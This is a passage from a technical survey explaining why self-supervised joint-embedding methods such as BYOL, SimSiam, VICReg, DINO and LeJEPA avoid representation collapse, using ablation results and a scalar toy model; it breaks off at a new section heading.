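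The researchers trained more than 800 versions of a JEPA with a linear encoder on three tabular datasets, varying the masking and the predictor's initial scale. Downstream performance changed sharply near the predicted boundary at μ = 1. With light masking, raising the predictor's initial scale from small to large lowered the average normalized accuracy from 0.87 to 0.59 and the final effective rank from 16.3 to 5.9. The final loss also fell, from 0.098 to 0.031. Across 810 runs, the correlation between the rank budget and the effective rank was 0.91 on two of the datasets and 0.62 on the third.

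The evidence is weaker outside linear models. The paper also reports results for T-JEPA, a nonlinear version for tabular data. With small initial predictors and heavy masking, the upper quartile of μ was only 0.55 at the start, yet the effective rank rose from 7.7 to 17.1. The typical ratio was low enough to suggest collapse, although a few directions may have had ratios above 1.

The theory also led to ResidualPred, a new transformer predictor that starts close to the identity function, passing representations through almost unchanged. It raised the accuracy of an image JEPA on a 100-class version of ImageNet from 37.1 to 42.7 percent. In the scalar model, starting at the identity means p = 1 and μ = 0.9, so the encoder avoids collapse only if its weight starts above about 0.44 and the predictor can learn. When the researchers froze ResidualPred at its initial values, the representations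 collapsed and the entire gain disappeared.

A predictor and a stop-gradient that prevent collapse in one network may not be enough in another. In *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, Li, Efros and Pathak found that SimSiam is extremely sensitive to model size. The scalar model can't capture this because its encoder is a single number.

### The batch-normalization dispute

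Soon after BYOL appeared in 2020, a different explanation for its success attracted attention. A 2020 blog post by the AI company Imbue, *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)*, describes an attempt to reproduce the method. The team had reused code for a contrastive method and accidentally left batch normalization out of the projection and prediction layers. Their network performed no better than one with random weights.

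They then trained several versions on STL-10 for ten epochs. Accuracy was 57.7 percent with batch normalization in both the projection and prediction layers and 28.3 percent without any, compared with 28.8 percent for a random network. Batch normalization in just one set of layers was enough for learning. Accuracy was 55.3 percent when only the projection layers had it and 48 percent when only the prediction layers did. Layer normalization, which rescales each image's activations without using the rest of the batch, gave only 29.4 percent.

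The failed networks had collapsed. Without normalization in these layers, the average cosine similarity between representations of different images was 0.9999. In standard BYOL, it was 0.27 for different images and 0.88 for two views of the same image.

Imbue concluded that batch normalization was a hidden form of contrastive learning. It subtracts the batch average from each activation and rescales the result, so the outputs of a batch cannot all be the same. On this account, BYOL learns how each image differs from the average image, and the other images in the batch take the place of negative pairs. This explanation fitted the results well, including the failure of layer normalization. But the post also reported that a different optimizer or added weight decay allowed some learning without batch normalization, though with much worse results.

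Richemond, Grill and colleagues tested the explanation in *BYOL works even without batch statistics* (2020). They confirmed that removing all batch normalization from BYOL reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0.1 percent, while SimCLR still worked reasonably well without it. With batch normalization only in the main encoder, BYOL reached 72.1 percent after 300 epochs. They suspected that batch normalization's real contribution was to correct badly scaled initial weights. Poor scaling makes any deep network harder to train, and in BYOL it also produces poor targets, because the network generates its own targets.

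To separate the two effects, they passed one batch through a network with batch normalization and recorded the mean and spread of each activation. They used these numbers to set the initial scales and offsets, then removed batch normalization before training. The network therefore started with well-scaled activations but could not compare images within a batch. It reached 65.7 percent after 1,000 epochs, compared with 74.3 percent for ordinary BYOL, so it had not collapsed.

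That left a gap of almost nine points, which hidden contrastive learning might still have explained. Richemond and colleagues replaced batch normalization with group normalization, which rescales groups of activations within a single image, and weight standardization, which rescales the network's weights. Neither operation combines information from different images, yet accuracy rose to 73.9 percent. This result refutes the claim that BYOL needs batch statistics. The remaining difference of 0.4 points does not measure their effect, because the researchers had also adjusted the learning rate, weight decay and speed of the momentum target.

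These experiments showed that batch normalization is not necessary to prevent collapse. It is not sufficient either, since SimSiam collapsed without its stop-gradient even with batch normalization. Imbue had correctly found that its version of BYOL failed without batch normalization. But batch normalization both rescales activations and mixes information between images, and removing it eliminated both effects at once.

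## Momentum targets: learning from a slow copy of oneself

BYOL grew out of an experiment in which Grill and colleagues froze a randomly initialized network and trained a second network to predict the first network's representations of ImageNet photographs. A classifier using the random network's representations reached 1.4 percent accuracy, while one using the second network's representations reached 18.8 percent.

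The natural next step is to freeze the improved network, train another to predict it, and repeat. BYOL does this continuously with two networks. Gradient descent trains the online network, while the target network is a moving average of past versions of the online one. Both have an encoder followed by a small projection network, but only the online network has a predictor. A training step goes as follows:

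1. Make two views of each image in the batch.
2. Pass one view through the online network and its predictor, and the other through the target network.
3. Scale both outputs to length 1 and compute the squared distance between them. Swap the views and add the second distance.
4. Update the online network and predictor by gradient descent, treating the target network's outputs as constants.
5. Move the target network's weights slightly towards the online network's.

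With θ for the online weights and ξ for the target weights, the last step is

ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ

In BYOL's main runs τ starts at 0.996, so each step closes 0.4 percent of the gap between the two networks. If the online weights stayed fixed, the gap would halve every 173 steps. τ rises to 1 during training, so the target barely changes by the end. The 2026 model in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* still uses the same starting and final values.

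The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where updating a network also changes the targets it will learn from next. Many systems steady this process by computing the targets with a separate copy of the network, called a target network. Most keep the copy fixed for a while and then replace it, whereas BYOL's copy changes a little at every step.

An earlier method, Mean Teacher, also trained image classifiers to agree with an averaged copy of themselves, but it used some labelled images. BYOL without its predictor, which is roughly Mean Teacher without the labels, had an accuracy of 0.2 percent, so a slow target alone is not enough to prevent collapse.

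### The averaging rate

Grill and colleagues varied τ in runs of 300 epochs. The values between 0 and 1 are starting values, from which τ again rose to 1 during training.

| Target | τ | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen random network | 1 | 18.8 |
| Moving average | 0.999 | 69.8 |
| Moving average | 0.99 | 72.5 |
| Moving average | 0.9 | 68.4 |
| Current online network | 0 | 0.3 |

A frozen target is stable but never improves, so the learner gets only one round of improvement over a random network. An instantly updated target is always as good as the learner, but here it made training fail. Decay rates from 0.9 to 0.999 were workable compromises. The best rate probably depends on the length of training, since a slower target needs more steps to reflect the learner's progress.

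Averaging also helps when collapse is not a threat. Adding a momentum target to SimCLR, which has negative pairs, raised its accuracy from 69.4 to 70.7 percent. A stop-gradient without averaging gave 69.2 percent, so the gain came from the averaging.

### Why SimSiam works without averaging

SimSiam is roughly BYOL with τ = 0, and it works, so the failure in the last row of the table needs an explanation. Grill and colleagues give part of one in an appendix, where they kept the instant target but let the predictor learn faster than the rest of the network.

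With equal learning rates, accuracy was 5.5 percent. (Other tables in the same paper give 0.3 and 3.2 percent for an instant target, so the exact figure is unreliable, but all three are failures.) Doubling the predictor's learning rate raised accuracy to 62.8 percent, and multiplying it by ten gave 66.6 percent. When the projection network also learned ten times as fast, accuracy fell to 8.3 percent. The predictor apparently has to learn faster than the network that supplies its inputs.

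Grill and colleagues suggest that the momentum target mainly keeps the predictor close to optimal, because a slowly changing target is easier to track. The scalar model shows why a near-optimal predictor would help. Let the target have its own weight a, so that the loss is ½ E(pwx₁ − ax₂)². The best predictor is p = 0.9a/w, which brings the loss to 0.095a² whatever the value of w, so shrinking the encoder doesn't lower it. Shrinking the target would, but gradient descent doesn't train the target.

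An optimal predictor doesn't guarantee good representations. When Grill and colleagues computed the best linear predictor for every batch, with no averaging, accuracy was 52.5 percent. The representations didn't collapse, but accuracy was well below that of ordinary BYOL. Tian and colleagues found much the same on STL-10.

A fast predictor can't be the whole explanation for SimSiam either. The predictor normally keeps its full learning rate while the encoder's rate decays, but SimSiam still reached 67.7 percent accuracy when both rates decayed. It also differs from BYOL in optimizer, batch size, weight decay and predictor shape, any of which might matter.

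Chen and He conclude that a momentum target is unnecessary for preventing collapse but may improve accuracy. In their comparison, SimSiam reached 68.1 percent accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 66.5 percent for BYOL. After 800 epochs, BYOL was more accurate, with 74.3 percent compared with 71.3 percent for SimSiam.

### Speed and outcome in the scalar model

How fast the target moves affects how quickly the scalar model collapses or escapes from collapse, but not which of the two happens. Suppose the predictor p is fixed and the target weight a follows w at speed β:

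dw/dt = 0.9pa − p²w and da/dt = β(w − a)

If both weights grow or shrink in proportion to e^(λt), substituting this into the two equations and eliminating w and a gives

λ² + (β + σ)λ + βσ(1 − μ) = 0

Here σ = p² is the decay, and μ = 0.9/p is the ratio of drive to decay from the previous section. *Drive vs. Decay* derives the same equation for each direction in a linear network.

The two solutions for λ add up to −(β + σ) and multiply to βσ(1 − μ). If μ is below 1, the product is positive, so both solutions are negative and the weights shrink to zero. If μ is above 1, the product is negative, so one solution is positive and the weights grow. Changing β changes the size of the product but not its sign, unless β is zero.

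The table gives the larger solution, which determines the long-run rate of growth or decay.

| Target speed β | p = 1 (μ = 0.9) | p = 0.5 (μ = 1.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | −0.009 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | −0.001 | 0.0075 |
| 0 (frozen) | 0 | 0 |

With p = 1 and β = 0.01, the encoder soon settles at about 0.9 times the target, which is the best linear prediction of one view from the other. The target then slowly shrinks towards the encoder, and the encoder shrinks with it. The weight halves about every 700 units of time, compared with every 7 for an instant target. Escape is also slower, since with p = 0.5 the weight doubles about every 93 units instead of every 3.5.

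A slow target can therefore make a run that will collapse look healthy. Starting from w = a = 1 with p = 1, the encoder's weight is still about 0.82 after 100 units of time if β = 0.01. With an instant target, it would be 0.00005. Anyone who stopped the slower run at that point might conclude that the momentum target had prevented collapse. GURU reports collapse in runs protected only by a slow copy, which is at least consistent with this.

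Letting the predictor learn does not change the result. The updates become

dw/dt = p(0.9a − pw) and dp/dt = w(0.9a − pw)

The quantity w² − p² still stays constant, however the target changes. For any β above zero, the three runs in the previous section's table end at the same values of w and p as before. The run that started at w = 0.3 and p = 1 still collapses, but it takes longer.

### Where real networks may differ

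In BYOL's own ablation, changing τ from 0.99 to 0 reduced accuracy from 72.5 to 0.3 percent, so the averaging did decide the outcome in that network, contrary to a simple reading of this result. The linear analysis assumes very small steps, describes the network only near collapse, and requires the drive to have real eigenvalues. A predictor that rotates representations can produce complex eigenvalues, and then β can affect whether the corresponding modes grow.

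The scalar model also has only one direction, whereas a real predictor has many that must align with the encoder's. Tian and colleagues argue that averaging helps with this alignment. While the encoder is growing quickly, its target lags behind and is smaller. If the target is 0.6 times the encoder, for example, the scalar predictor moves toward 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 instead of 0.9. As growth slows, the target catches up and this value rises. Tian and colleagues call this an "automatic curriculum", which gives the predictor's directions time to align with the encoder's while both are still small.

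In Tian and colleagues' experiments on STL-10, averaging raised accuracy, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the predictor. With a linear predictor forced to be symmetric, accuracy was 75.1 percent with averaging and 36.6 percent without. With an unrestricted linear predictor, it was 74.5 percent with averaging and 72.9 percent without. The symmetric predictor also worked without averaging (71.1 percent) when weight decay applied only to the predictor, so averaging is one of several ways to keep the two parts in step. They also warn that a very slow target delays learning and can leave more directions trapped near zero.

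### Frozen teachers

At β = 0 the target is a frozen teacher, so the learner can't pull it towards zero. BYOL's frozen random network was a poor teacher, but a frozen teacher doesn't have to be random.

In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained video models in two stages, a method they call SALT. They first trained a teacher to reconstruct the pixels of hidden regions. They then froze the teacher and trained a student, with a predictor, to predict the teacher's representations of hidden regions.

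SALT and V-JEPA 2, a leading video model with a momentum target, were trained on the same 3.6 million videos for the same total number of steps. At 300 million parameters, SALT's average accuracy over six benchmarks was 2.3 points higher, even though a third of its steps had gone into training the teacher.

The students also outperformed teachers of their own size or smaller. A bigger teacher did not help. For a student with 2 billion parameters, the best teacher had only 300 million, and the best division of 240,000 training steps gave 40,000 to the teacher. The student may surpass its teacher because it has to predict representations of regions it can't see, which requires learning how the parts of a video relate to each other. Copying the teacher would not require this.

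With a momentum target, the training loss may fall because the learner has improved or because its target has become easier to predict. Freezing the teacher rules out the second explanation, which makes the loss informative again. Among students of the same teacher, the loss accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in downstream accuracy. However, a student's loss doesn't show whether the teacher was a good choice, and neither the teacher's own loss nor the rank of its representations predicted how well its students would do.

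The choice of teacher matters. A teacher trained only on ImageNet photographs produced a student worse than V-JEPA 2, and Li and colleagues say they can't fully explain what makes a teacher good. The evidence for frozen teachers is strong for video, but the teacher had already been trained on a different objective, one that a constant output couldn't satisfy. A method that starts from a random network has no such teacher, so it needs some way to improve its target.

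### Anchoring to an earlier checkpoint

A momentum target also does little against slow deterioration, because the copy deteriorates along with the original. With τ = 0.999, weights from 5,000 or more steps ago together make up less than 1 percent of the average. If a problem takes hundreds of thousands of steps to develop, the target will have it too.

*DINOv3* (2025) describes such a problem in an image model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained with a momentum target for a million steps. The model produces one representation of the whole image and one of each small patch. Classification, which uses the whole-image representation, improved throughout training. Segmentation, which uses the patch representations to assign a class to every pixel, began to decline after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level. The representations of some patches had started to resemble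 those of unrelated patches elsewhere in the image. The outputs had not become constant, and classification accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

The researchers' remedy, Gram anchoring, brings back an earlier version of the network as a second teacher. For each image, they compute the similarity between every pair of patches, which gives a table called a Gram matrix. An added loss penalizes differences between the student's table and the earlier network's:

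‖XₛXₛᵀ − XgXgᵀ‖²

Each row of Xₛ is the student's representation of one patch, scaled to length 1, and Xg contains the earlier network's representations in the same form. The loss constrains only the similarities between patches, so rotating all the student's representations together would not change the loss. The student can therefore keep changing its representations as long as these similarities stay close to the earlier ones. The momentum copy still supplies the main training targets.

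The anchoring began after a million steps and repaired much of the damage within another 10,000. With an anchor from step 200,000, the segmentation score on a standard benchmark rose from 50.3 to 53.6 (out of 100), while classification accuracy fell from 88.2 to 88.0 percent. Computing the anchor's similarities from higher-resolution images raised the segmentation score to 55.7. An anchor from step 100,000 did equally well, but one from step 1,000,000 was worse because its patch features had already deteriorated.

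During this phase, the researchers also replaced the anchor with the current momentum target every 10,000 steps. The repair had improved the target by then, so it could serve as a better anchor for the next round. This is another way to combine a fixed target with an improving one, a choice that also arises when language models learn from averaged copies of themselves.

When the researchers later trained smaller models with the large one as a fixed teacher, the patch problem did not appear and they left out the anchoring. This suggests that the moving target contributed to the deterioration, although the students were also smaller than the models that had the problem.

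Other groups have adopted the method. *HERO* (2026), an image model for cancer tissue, anchors its final 20,000 training steps to a frozen checkpoint from step 200,000. But the benefits vary. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested an anchor taken from an earlier model, DINO. In a medium-sized network, the anchor made it much easier to match patches across views but had mixed effects on how well the patches preserved appearance. In a larger network, it helped the deeper layers preserve appearance but did not consistently improve matching.

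Someone also has to choose the checkpoint. The DINOv3 team could tell that step 200,000 was a good one because they had measured segmentation throughout training, using labelled images that were not used in the training loss.

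## Variance, covariance and distribution regularizers: making collapse costly

A regularizer (an extra term in the loss) can give a constant encoder a high loss, which stop-gradients, predictors and momentum targets cannot do. VICReg relies on regularizers alone to prevent collapse.

The method is named after the three terms in its loss: variance, invariance and covariance. All three apply to the 8,192 outputs of a second network, the expander, which takes the encoder's 2,048 outputs as input. After training, only the encoder is used. Bardes and colleagues give two reasons for the expander. It can discard information that differs between the two views, and because it is nonlinear, decorrelating its outputs also weakens more complicated dependencies among the encoder's outputs.

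For a batch of n images, let Z contain the d outputs for one view of each image, and Z′ those for the other view. The three terms are

s(Z, Z′) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z′ᵢ‖² (invariance)

v(Z) = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − Sⱼ) (variance)

c(Z) = (1/d) Σⱼ≠ₖ Cⱼₖ² (covariance)

Here Sⱼ is the standard deviation of output j over the batch, and Cⱼₖ is the covariance between outputs j and k. The full loss is

25 s(Z, Z′) + 25[v(Z) + v(Z′)] + c(Z) + c(Z′)

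The invariance term penalizes differences between the two views of an image. The variance term penalizes any output whose standard deviation is below 1, which rules out complete collapse but doesn't reward further spread. An encoder could satisfy both terms by computing one good feature and repeating it 8,192 times. The covariance term penalizes this dimensional collapse because repeated outputs are correlated. Even outputs that satisfy all three terms can be useless for later tasks.

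### The cost of collapse in the scalar model

In the scalar model, the mean squared difference between the two representations is 0.2w², since VICReg's invariance term has no factor of ½. The standard deviation on each branch is w. For w between 0 and 1, the total is

25 × 0.2w² + 25 × 2(1 − w) = 5w² + 50(1 − w)

Above w = 1 the variance penalty is zero and only 5w² remains.

| w | Invariance cost | Variance cost | Total |
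|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 25 | 26.25 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 11.25 | 0 | 11.25 |

The collapsed encoder still matches its views perfectly, but its loss is now ten times the loss at w = 1. Between 0 and 1 the slope of the loss is 10w − 50, which is negative, so every positive starting weight below 1 grows to 1. That includes w = 0.3, which could collapse with a predictor and a stop-gradient. Unlike a stop-gradient, the penalty also changes which weight has the lowest loss.

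The result depends on the loss weights. If the variance weight were 2.5 instead of 25, the total would be 5w² + 5(1 − w), which is lowest at w = 0.5. The encoder would lose half its spread but would not collapse.

It also matters that the penalty uses the standard deviation rather than the variance. The variance is w², which hardly changes when w is close to zero, so a penalty on it would push weakly when the encoder is nearest to collapse. At w = 0.1, the total above pushes the weight upwards with a slope of 49, but the slope would be only 9 if the penalty used w² instead of w. Bardes and colleagues warn that embeddings collapse with the variance version for this reason.

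The covariance term needs at least two outputs. Suppose both compute the same feature with w = 1. The invariance term is then 10 and the covariance term is 2, for a total loss of 12. If the second output switched to an independent feature whose views also correlate at 0.9, the total would fall to 10. But if the only other feature were noisier, with a correlation of 0.8 between views, using it would raise the total to 15, so repeating the first feature would give a lower loss despite the penalty for redundancy.

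### Ablations of VICReg

Bardes and colleagues trained VICReg on ImageNet for 100 epochs with different weights on the three terms.

| Invariance | Variance | Covariance | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Collapse |
| 25 | 0 | 1 | Collapse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 57.5 |
| 25 | 25 | 1 | 68.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Collapse |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Collapse |

The covariance term can't prevent complete collapse, because constant outputs have zero covariance. Once the variance term is in place, it adds 11 points.

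The runs in the last two rows collapsed even though all three terms were present. The covariance term may be part of the cause, because it also falls when the outputs shrink. Halving every output divides it by 16. The variance term then has to outweigh both the invariance and covariance terms, and a weight of 1 was apparently too small. When the invariance and variance weights were equal and well above the covariance weight, their exact values made little difference, with accuracy at 68.1 percent when both were 5 and 68.3 percent when both were 50.

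The variance penalty also improved other methods. SimSiam collapsed without its predictor, but reached 56.8 percent with the variance penalty and 66.1 percent with both variance and covariance penalties. The variance penalty raised SimSiam without batch normalization from 35.1 to 67.3 percent, and unmodified BYOL from 69.3 to 70.2 percent. Bardes and colleagues suggest that momentum targets and stop-gradients may allow a very slow collapse, which the variance penalty corrects.

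VICReg regularizes each branch separately, so the branches don't have to share weights or an architecture. It reached 66.2 percent accuracy with a ResNet-50 on one branch and a small vision transformer on the other. BYOL can't be used this way, since its target network is a copy of the network it trains. However, VICReg was slightly less accurate than BYOL, reaching 73.2 percent after 1,000 epochs compared with BYOL's 74.3.

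### Barlow Twins and DINO

VICReg borrowed its covariance term from a slightly earlier method. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, compute the correlation Rⱼₖ between output j on one view and output k on the other, over a batch. Their loss is

Σⱼ (1 − Rⱼⱼ)² + 0.005 Σⱼ≠ₖ Rⱼₖ²

The target is the identity matrix. Each output should correlate perfectly with itself across views and not at all with any other output.

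Correlations don't depend on scale, so in the scalar model R is 0.9 for every non-zero w. The loss is therefore always 0.01, and its gradient doesn't push w up or down. Barlow Twins removes the reward for shrinking but doesn't penalize it as VICReg does. Bardes and colleagues point out that the unnormalized outputs in Barlow Twins can therefore drift towards a constant, which could cause numerical trouble. In practice, a small constant in the denominator of the correlation prevents this trouble.

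The ablations resemble VICReg's. After 300 epochs, the full loss gave 71.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet. With only the diagonal terms, which make the views agree, accuracy was 57.3 percent, so redundancy between outputs again lowered accuracy by more than ten points. With only the off-diagonal terms, it was 0.1 percent, since nothing required the two views of an image to match. Zbontar and colleagues also tested a version without batch normalization in its projection layers. Replacing correlations with covariances in that version lowered accuracy from 71.2 to 53.4 percent, which shows how much the method depends on normalization.

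DINO, an image method that Caron and colleagues introduced in 2021, prevents collapse by adjusting the targets rather than adding a penalty. It keeps a stop-gradient and a momentum target network, called the teacher. The student and teacher networks both turn their outputs into probabilities over thousands of unnamed classes, and the student learns to match the teacher's. The networks can collapse either by putting every image in the same class with near certainty or by giving equal probability to all classes for every image.

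Centering subtracts a running average of the teacher's outputs before they become probabilities. A class that scores highly for every image loses its advantage, which blocks collapse to a single class. On its own, centering encourages equal probabilities for every image. Sharpening divides the teacher's outputs by a small number, the temperature, which exaggerates the differences between them. This blocks collapse to equal probabilities, but on its own it would amplify any class that tends to score higher than the others until that class dominated for every image.

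For example, suppose there are two classes and the teacher's centred outputs for a photograph are 0.05 and −0.05. With a temperature of 0.04, the teacher's probabilities are 92 and 8 percent. A student with the same outputs and a temperature of 0.1 gives probabilities of 73 and 27 percent, so training pushes it to separate the classes further. Centring ensures that this push favours different classes for different photographs. When Caron and colleagues removed either operation, the outputs collapsed.

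### What variances and covariances miss

Let one output u follow a standard normal distribution, and let a second output equal u or −u with equal probability. Both have a standard deviation of 1 and their covariance is zero, so they satisfy VICReg's variance and covariance penalties. Yet the two outputs are far from independent, because each determines the absolute value of the other, and plotting one against the other gives an X.

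In *Radial-VCReg*, Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on an X-shaped distribution. Gradient descent on the variance and covariance penalties alone left the points where they were. They then added a penalty on the lengths of the representations. If a representation's d outputs are independent and standard normal, its length is close to √d and follows the chi distribution. The new penalty measures how far the actual lengths r depart from this distribution. One part averages ½r² − (d − 1) log r, which is lowest at r = √(d − 1), while another rewards variation in length so that the lengths don't all settle at that value.

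The extra term made the X rounder. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the term raised accuracy from 64.2 to 66.0 percent with 512 projector outputs, but only from 68.0 to 68.3 percent with 2,048. Kuang and colleagues say the correct distribution of lengths is necessary but not sufficient for a Gaussian, since the directions can still have the wrong distribution.

### LeJEPA and the Gaussian target

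*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) pushes the whole distribution of representations toward an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction.

Balestriero and LeCun assume that we don't know what later tasks will need. If we fit a linear model to predict labels from representations, the uncertainty of each coefficient is inversely proportional to the variance in that direction. Two directions with variances of 1 and 1 give a total uncertainty of 1 + 1 = 2 units. Variances of 1.8 and 0.2 have the same sum but give 0.56 + 5 = 5.56 units. They also prove that, with the usual penalty on large coefficients, unequal variances increase the bias for at least one possible task.

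This supports equal spread but not any particular shape. The argument for a Gaussian shape uses predictors that average the labels of nearby examples. The main part of their error bound is lowest for an isotropic Gaussian. The theorem concerns the worst case over possible tasks, so it doesn't establish that a Gaussian is best for any particular task, such as recognizing animals.

Checking the shape of a distribution in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so their regularizer, SIGReg, checks it one dimension at a time:

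1. Draw random directions, 1,024 by default, and draw new ones at every training step.
2. Project the batch onto each direction a, which turns each representation z into a single number, a·z.
3. Measure how far the projected values are from a standard normal distribution.
4. Average the results over the directions and add them to the loss.

The method relies on the fact that a distribution is determined by its projections onto all directions (the Cramér–Wold theorem). For example, the X-shaped distribution has normal horizontal and vertical projections, but its projection onto a diagonal puts half the points at exactly zero.

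For the third step, SIGReg uses the Epps–Pulley test. With N representations in the batch, it computes

N ∫ |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² q(t) dt, where φ(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ e^(it a·zᵢ)

The function φ, the empirical characteristic function, encodes the distribution of the projected values. Its counterpart for a standard normal is e^(−t²/2), and q gives less weight to large t. Balestriero and LeCun chose this test because its gradients stay bounded and it needs only averages, which are easy to compute across many processors. Matching more and more moments (averages of powers of the outputs) would also constrain the shape, but high powers make the gradients unstable. If the test compares only the mean and standard deviation, the method becomes equivalent to VICReg as the number of directions grows.

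The full loss weights SIGReg by 0.05 and the matching loss by 0.95. In the scalar model with normally distributed inputs and a batch of 128, the full loss is about 2.6 for the collapsed encoder and about 0.1 for w = 1, so collapse is no longer optimal, as in VICReg.

LeJEPA trained without collapse when Balestriero and LeCun removed the predictor, stop-gradient and momentum target. ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, reached 79 percent accuracy on ImageNet, and a larger one with 1.8 billion parameters also trained stably. About 50 smaller networks from eight families all reached 91.5 to 95 percent on a ten-class subset. Averaging the weights of the network that supplies the targets still slightly improved vision transformers, much as it had helped SimCLR.

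The training loss also tracked accuracy, unlike the loss in Hong's stop-gradient experiments, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 across runs. Dividing the loss by a power of the regularizer's weight raised the correlation to nearly 0.99, although finding the right power required knowing the accuracies.

These results show that regularization can prevent collapse without the older devices, as VICReg and Barlow Twins had already suggested, but not that it gives better representations. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* keeps both the momentum target and the stop-gradient, and reports higher accuracy than LeJEPA with the same architecture. However, its training schedule was longer, so the comparison is inconclusive.

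### Is the Gaussian target enforced, and should it be?

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, dispute both the regularizer and its target. They constructed batches of 256 representations with 64 outputs, confined them to fewer than 64 dimensions, and adjusted them by gradient descent to minimize SIGReg. The test accepted every batch that used only 48 dimensions and 90 percent of those that used only 32. Using more random directions didn't help, but the test rejected the 48-dimensional batches when the batch size was increased to 1,024.

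The explanation is sampling noise. If representations occupy r of d dimensions, some directions have more variance than others. Across random directions, the variance itself varies by

2(d − r) / (r(d + 2))

For d = 64 and r = 48, this is about 0.010. But even for a perfect Gaussian, the variance measured in a batch of N samples itself has a variance of about 2/N. With a batch of 256, that is 0.008, so the missing dimensions are hard to distinguish from sampling noise. With a batch of 1,024, the noise drops to 0.002 and the missing dimensions become detectable. Neither the 0.010 nor the noise depends on the number of random directions.

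Optimizing batches to pass a test is a harsher check than real training, which draws new images and new directions at every step. But Das and Chaudhari also measured the effective number of dimensions during ordinary LeJEPA training, and it stayed well below the maximum throughout.

They attribute part of this to a conflict between two terms in the loss, the matching loss and SIGReg. If all views of an image have representations of length ρ, the matching loss for that image is proportional to ρ²D, where D measures how much the directions of its views disagree. The matching loss therefore falls when ambiguous images, which have a large D, get short representations. This is the scalar model's incentive to shrink, applied to one image at a time. It conflicts with SIGReg, which pushes the representations toward an isotropic Gaussian, where length must be independent of direction.

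Das and Chaudhari replace SIGReg with separate penalties on the lengths of image embeddings and the angles between them. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SIGReg reached 78.9 percent accuracy and the new penalties reached 81.0 percent. Adding a term that forced length and direction to be independent, which is part of the Gaussian requirement, lowered accuracy to 80.0 percent. Das and Chaudhari also prove that correct lengths and directions are enough to prevent dimensional collapse, even if the two depend on each other.

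The final version, PolarReg, reached 82.4 percent. It computes a target for each representation by moving the representation towards the desired lengths and angles, then applies a stop-gradient to the target. The stop-gradient has a different role than in SimSiam, because PolarReg's targets are spread out by construction and a constant output can't match them. On the full ImageNet, PolarReg reached 76.7 percent with a medium-sized vision transformer after 400 epochs, compared with 78.2 percent in the same table for DINO, which uses the older combination of devices.

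### Why predictive losses need something extra

Huang (2026), in *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, explains the need for such devices in terms of probability. Let a be the representation of the context view and b that of the target view. The negative logarithm of their joint probability density has two parts:

−log p(a, b) = −log p(b | a) − log p(a)

A plain predictive loss measures how well a predicts b, which corresponds to the conditional part of the joint density. It has no term for the overall distribution of the representations, so a constant encoder satisfies it perfectly. Huang argues that stop-gradients, momentum targets and variance penalties make up for the missing term, and proposes modelling the joint density directly.

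Adding the missing term does not prevent collapse by itself. Huang finds that if the model's covariance comes from the current batch, the part of the likelihood meant to pull matching views together becomes constant and no longer trains the encoder. In the scalar model, the rest of the negative log-likelihood is 2 log w plus a constant, which falls without limit as w approaches zero. This naive version would therefore reward collapse even more strongly than the original matching loss. Huang proposes several remedies, including learned cluster centres and a memory of past representations.

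Mutual information, which measures how much one representation reveals about the other, separates the two requirements more clearly. Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026), in *Dataset-Level Regularization for Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning*, write it as

I(Z₁; Z₂) = H(Z₁) − H(Z₁ | Z₂)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Making the views agree lowers the second entropy, while a regularizer has to keep the first one high. Minimizing the joint negative log-likelihood of a well-fitted model lowers both kinds of entropy, which is why it needs further protection.

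### Batches that don't represent the dataset

The variance, covariance and SIGReg terms are meant to control how representations vary over the whole dataset, but training usually estimates this variation from one batch, and small batches give poor estimates. Suppose the scalar encoder is at w = 1 and its inputs are normally distributed. In a batch of four, the measured standard deviation falls below 1 about 61 percent of the time, so VICReg penalizes most batches even though the true standard deviation is already 1. In a batch of 256, the measurement is typically off by about 4 percent.

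Balestriero and LeCun show that the average error in SIGReg's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the batch size, and report that this error caused no trouble even with batches of 16. But a small average error still allows large errors in individual steps. Almpanakis and Kreshuk found that with small batches, the regularizer's gradient sometimes pointed against the gradient computed from all the data.

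They fix this by computing the regularizer's targets from the whole dataset. Periodically, they pass every training image through the encoder, project the representations onto random directions, and sort the projected values. Each value's target is the value of the same rank in an evenly spaced Gaussian sample. Between these updates, the targets stay fixed while ordinary training pulls each image's projected values towards them. Because no step compares images within a batch, the method works even with a batch of one.

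This raised a linear classifier's accuracy from 45.6 to 58.4 percent, averaged over small batch sizes and several natural image datasets. The baseline was a version of SIGReg that uses the same sorting procedure within each batch, rather than LeJEPA's Epps–Pulley test, so the gain may not fully carry over to LeJEPA. A corresponding change to SimCLR made almost no difference on natural images (59.4 to 59.5 percent) but raised accuracy on two-dimensional biomedical images from 63.6 to 70.1 percent.

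Stored targets become outdated as the encoder changes. Almpanakis and Kreshuk found that this happens faster early in training, so the targets need refreshing more often then. Using the whole dataset also doesn't correct imbalances within it. If one class is rare, its images have little influence on the overall distribution, and the stored targets reproduce this weighting. Giving rare classes more influence requires class labels, which self-supervised training doesn't supply.

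## Solutions that pass the checks and are still useless

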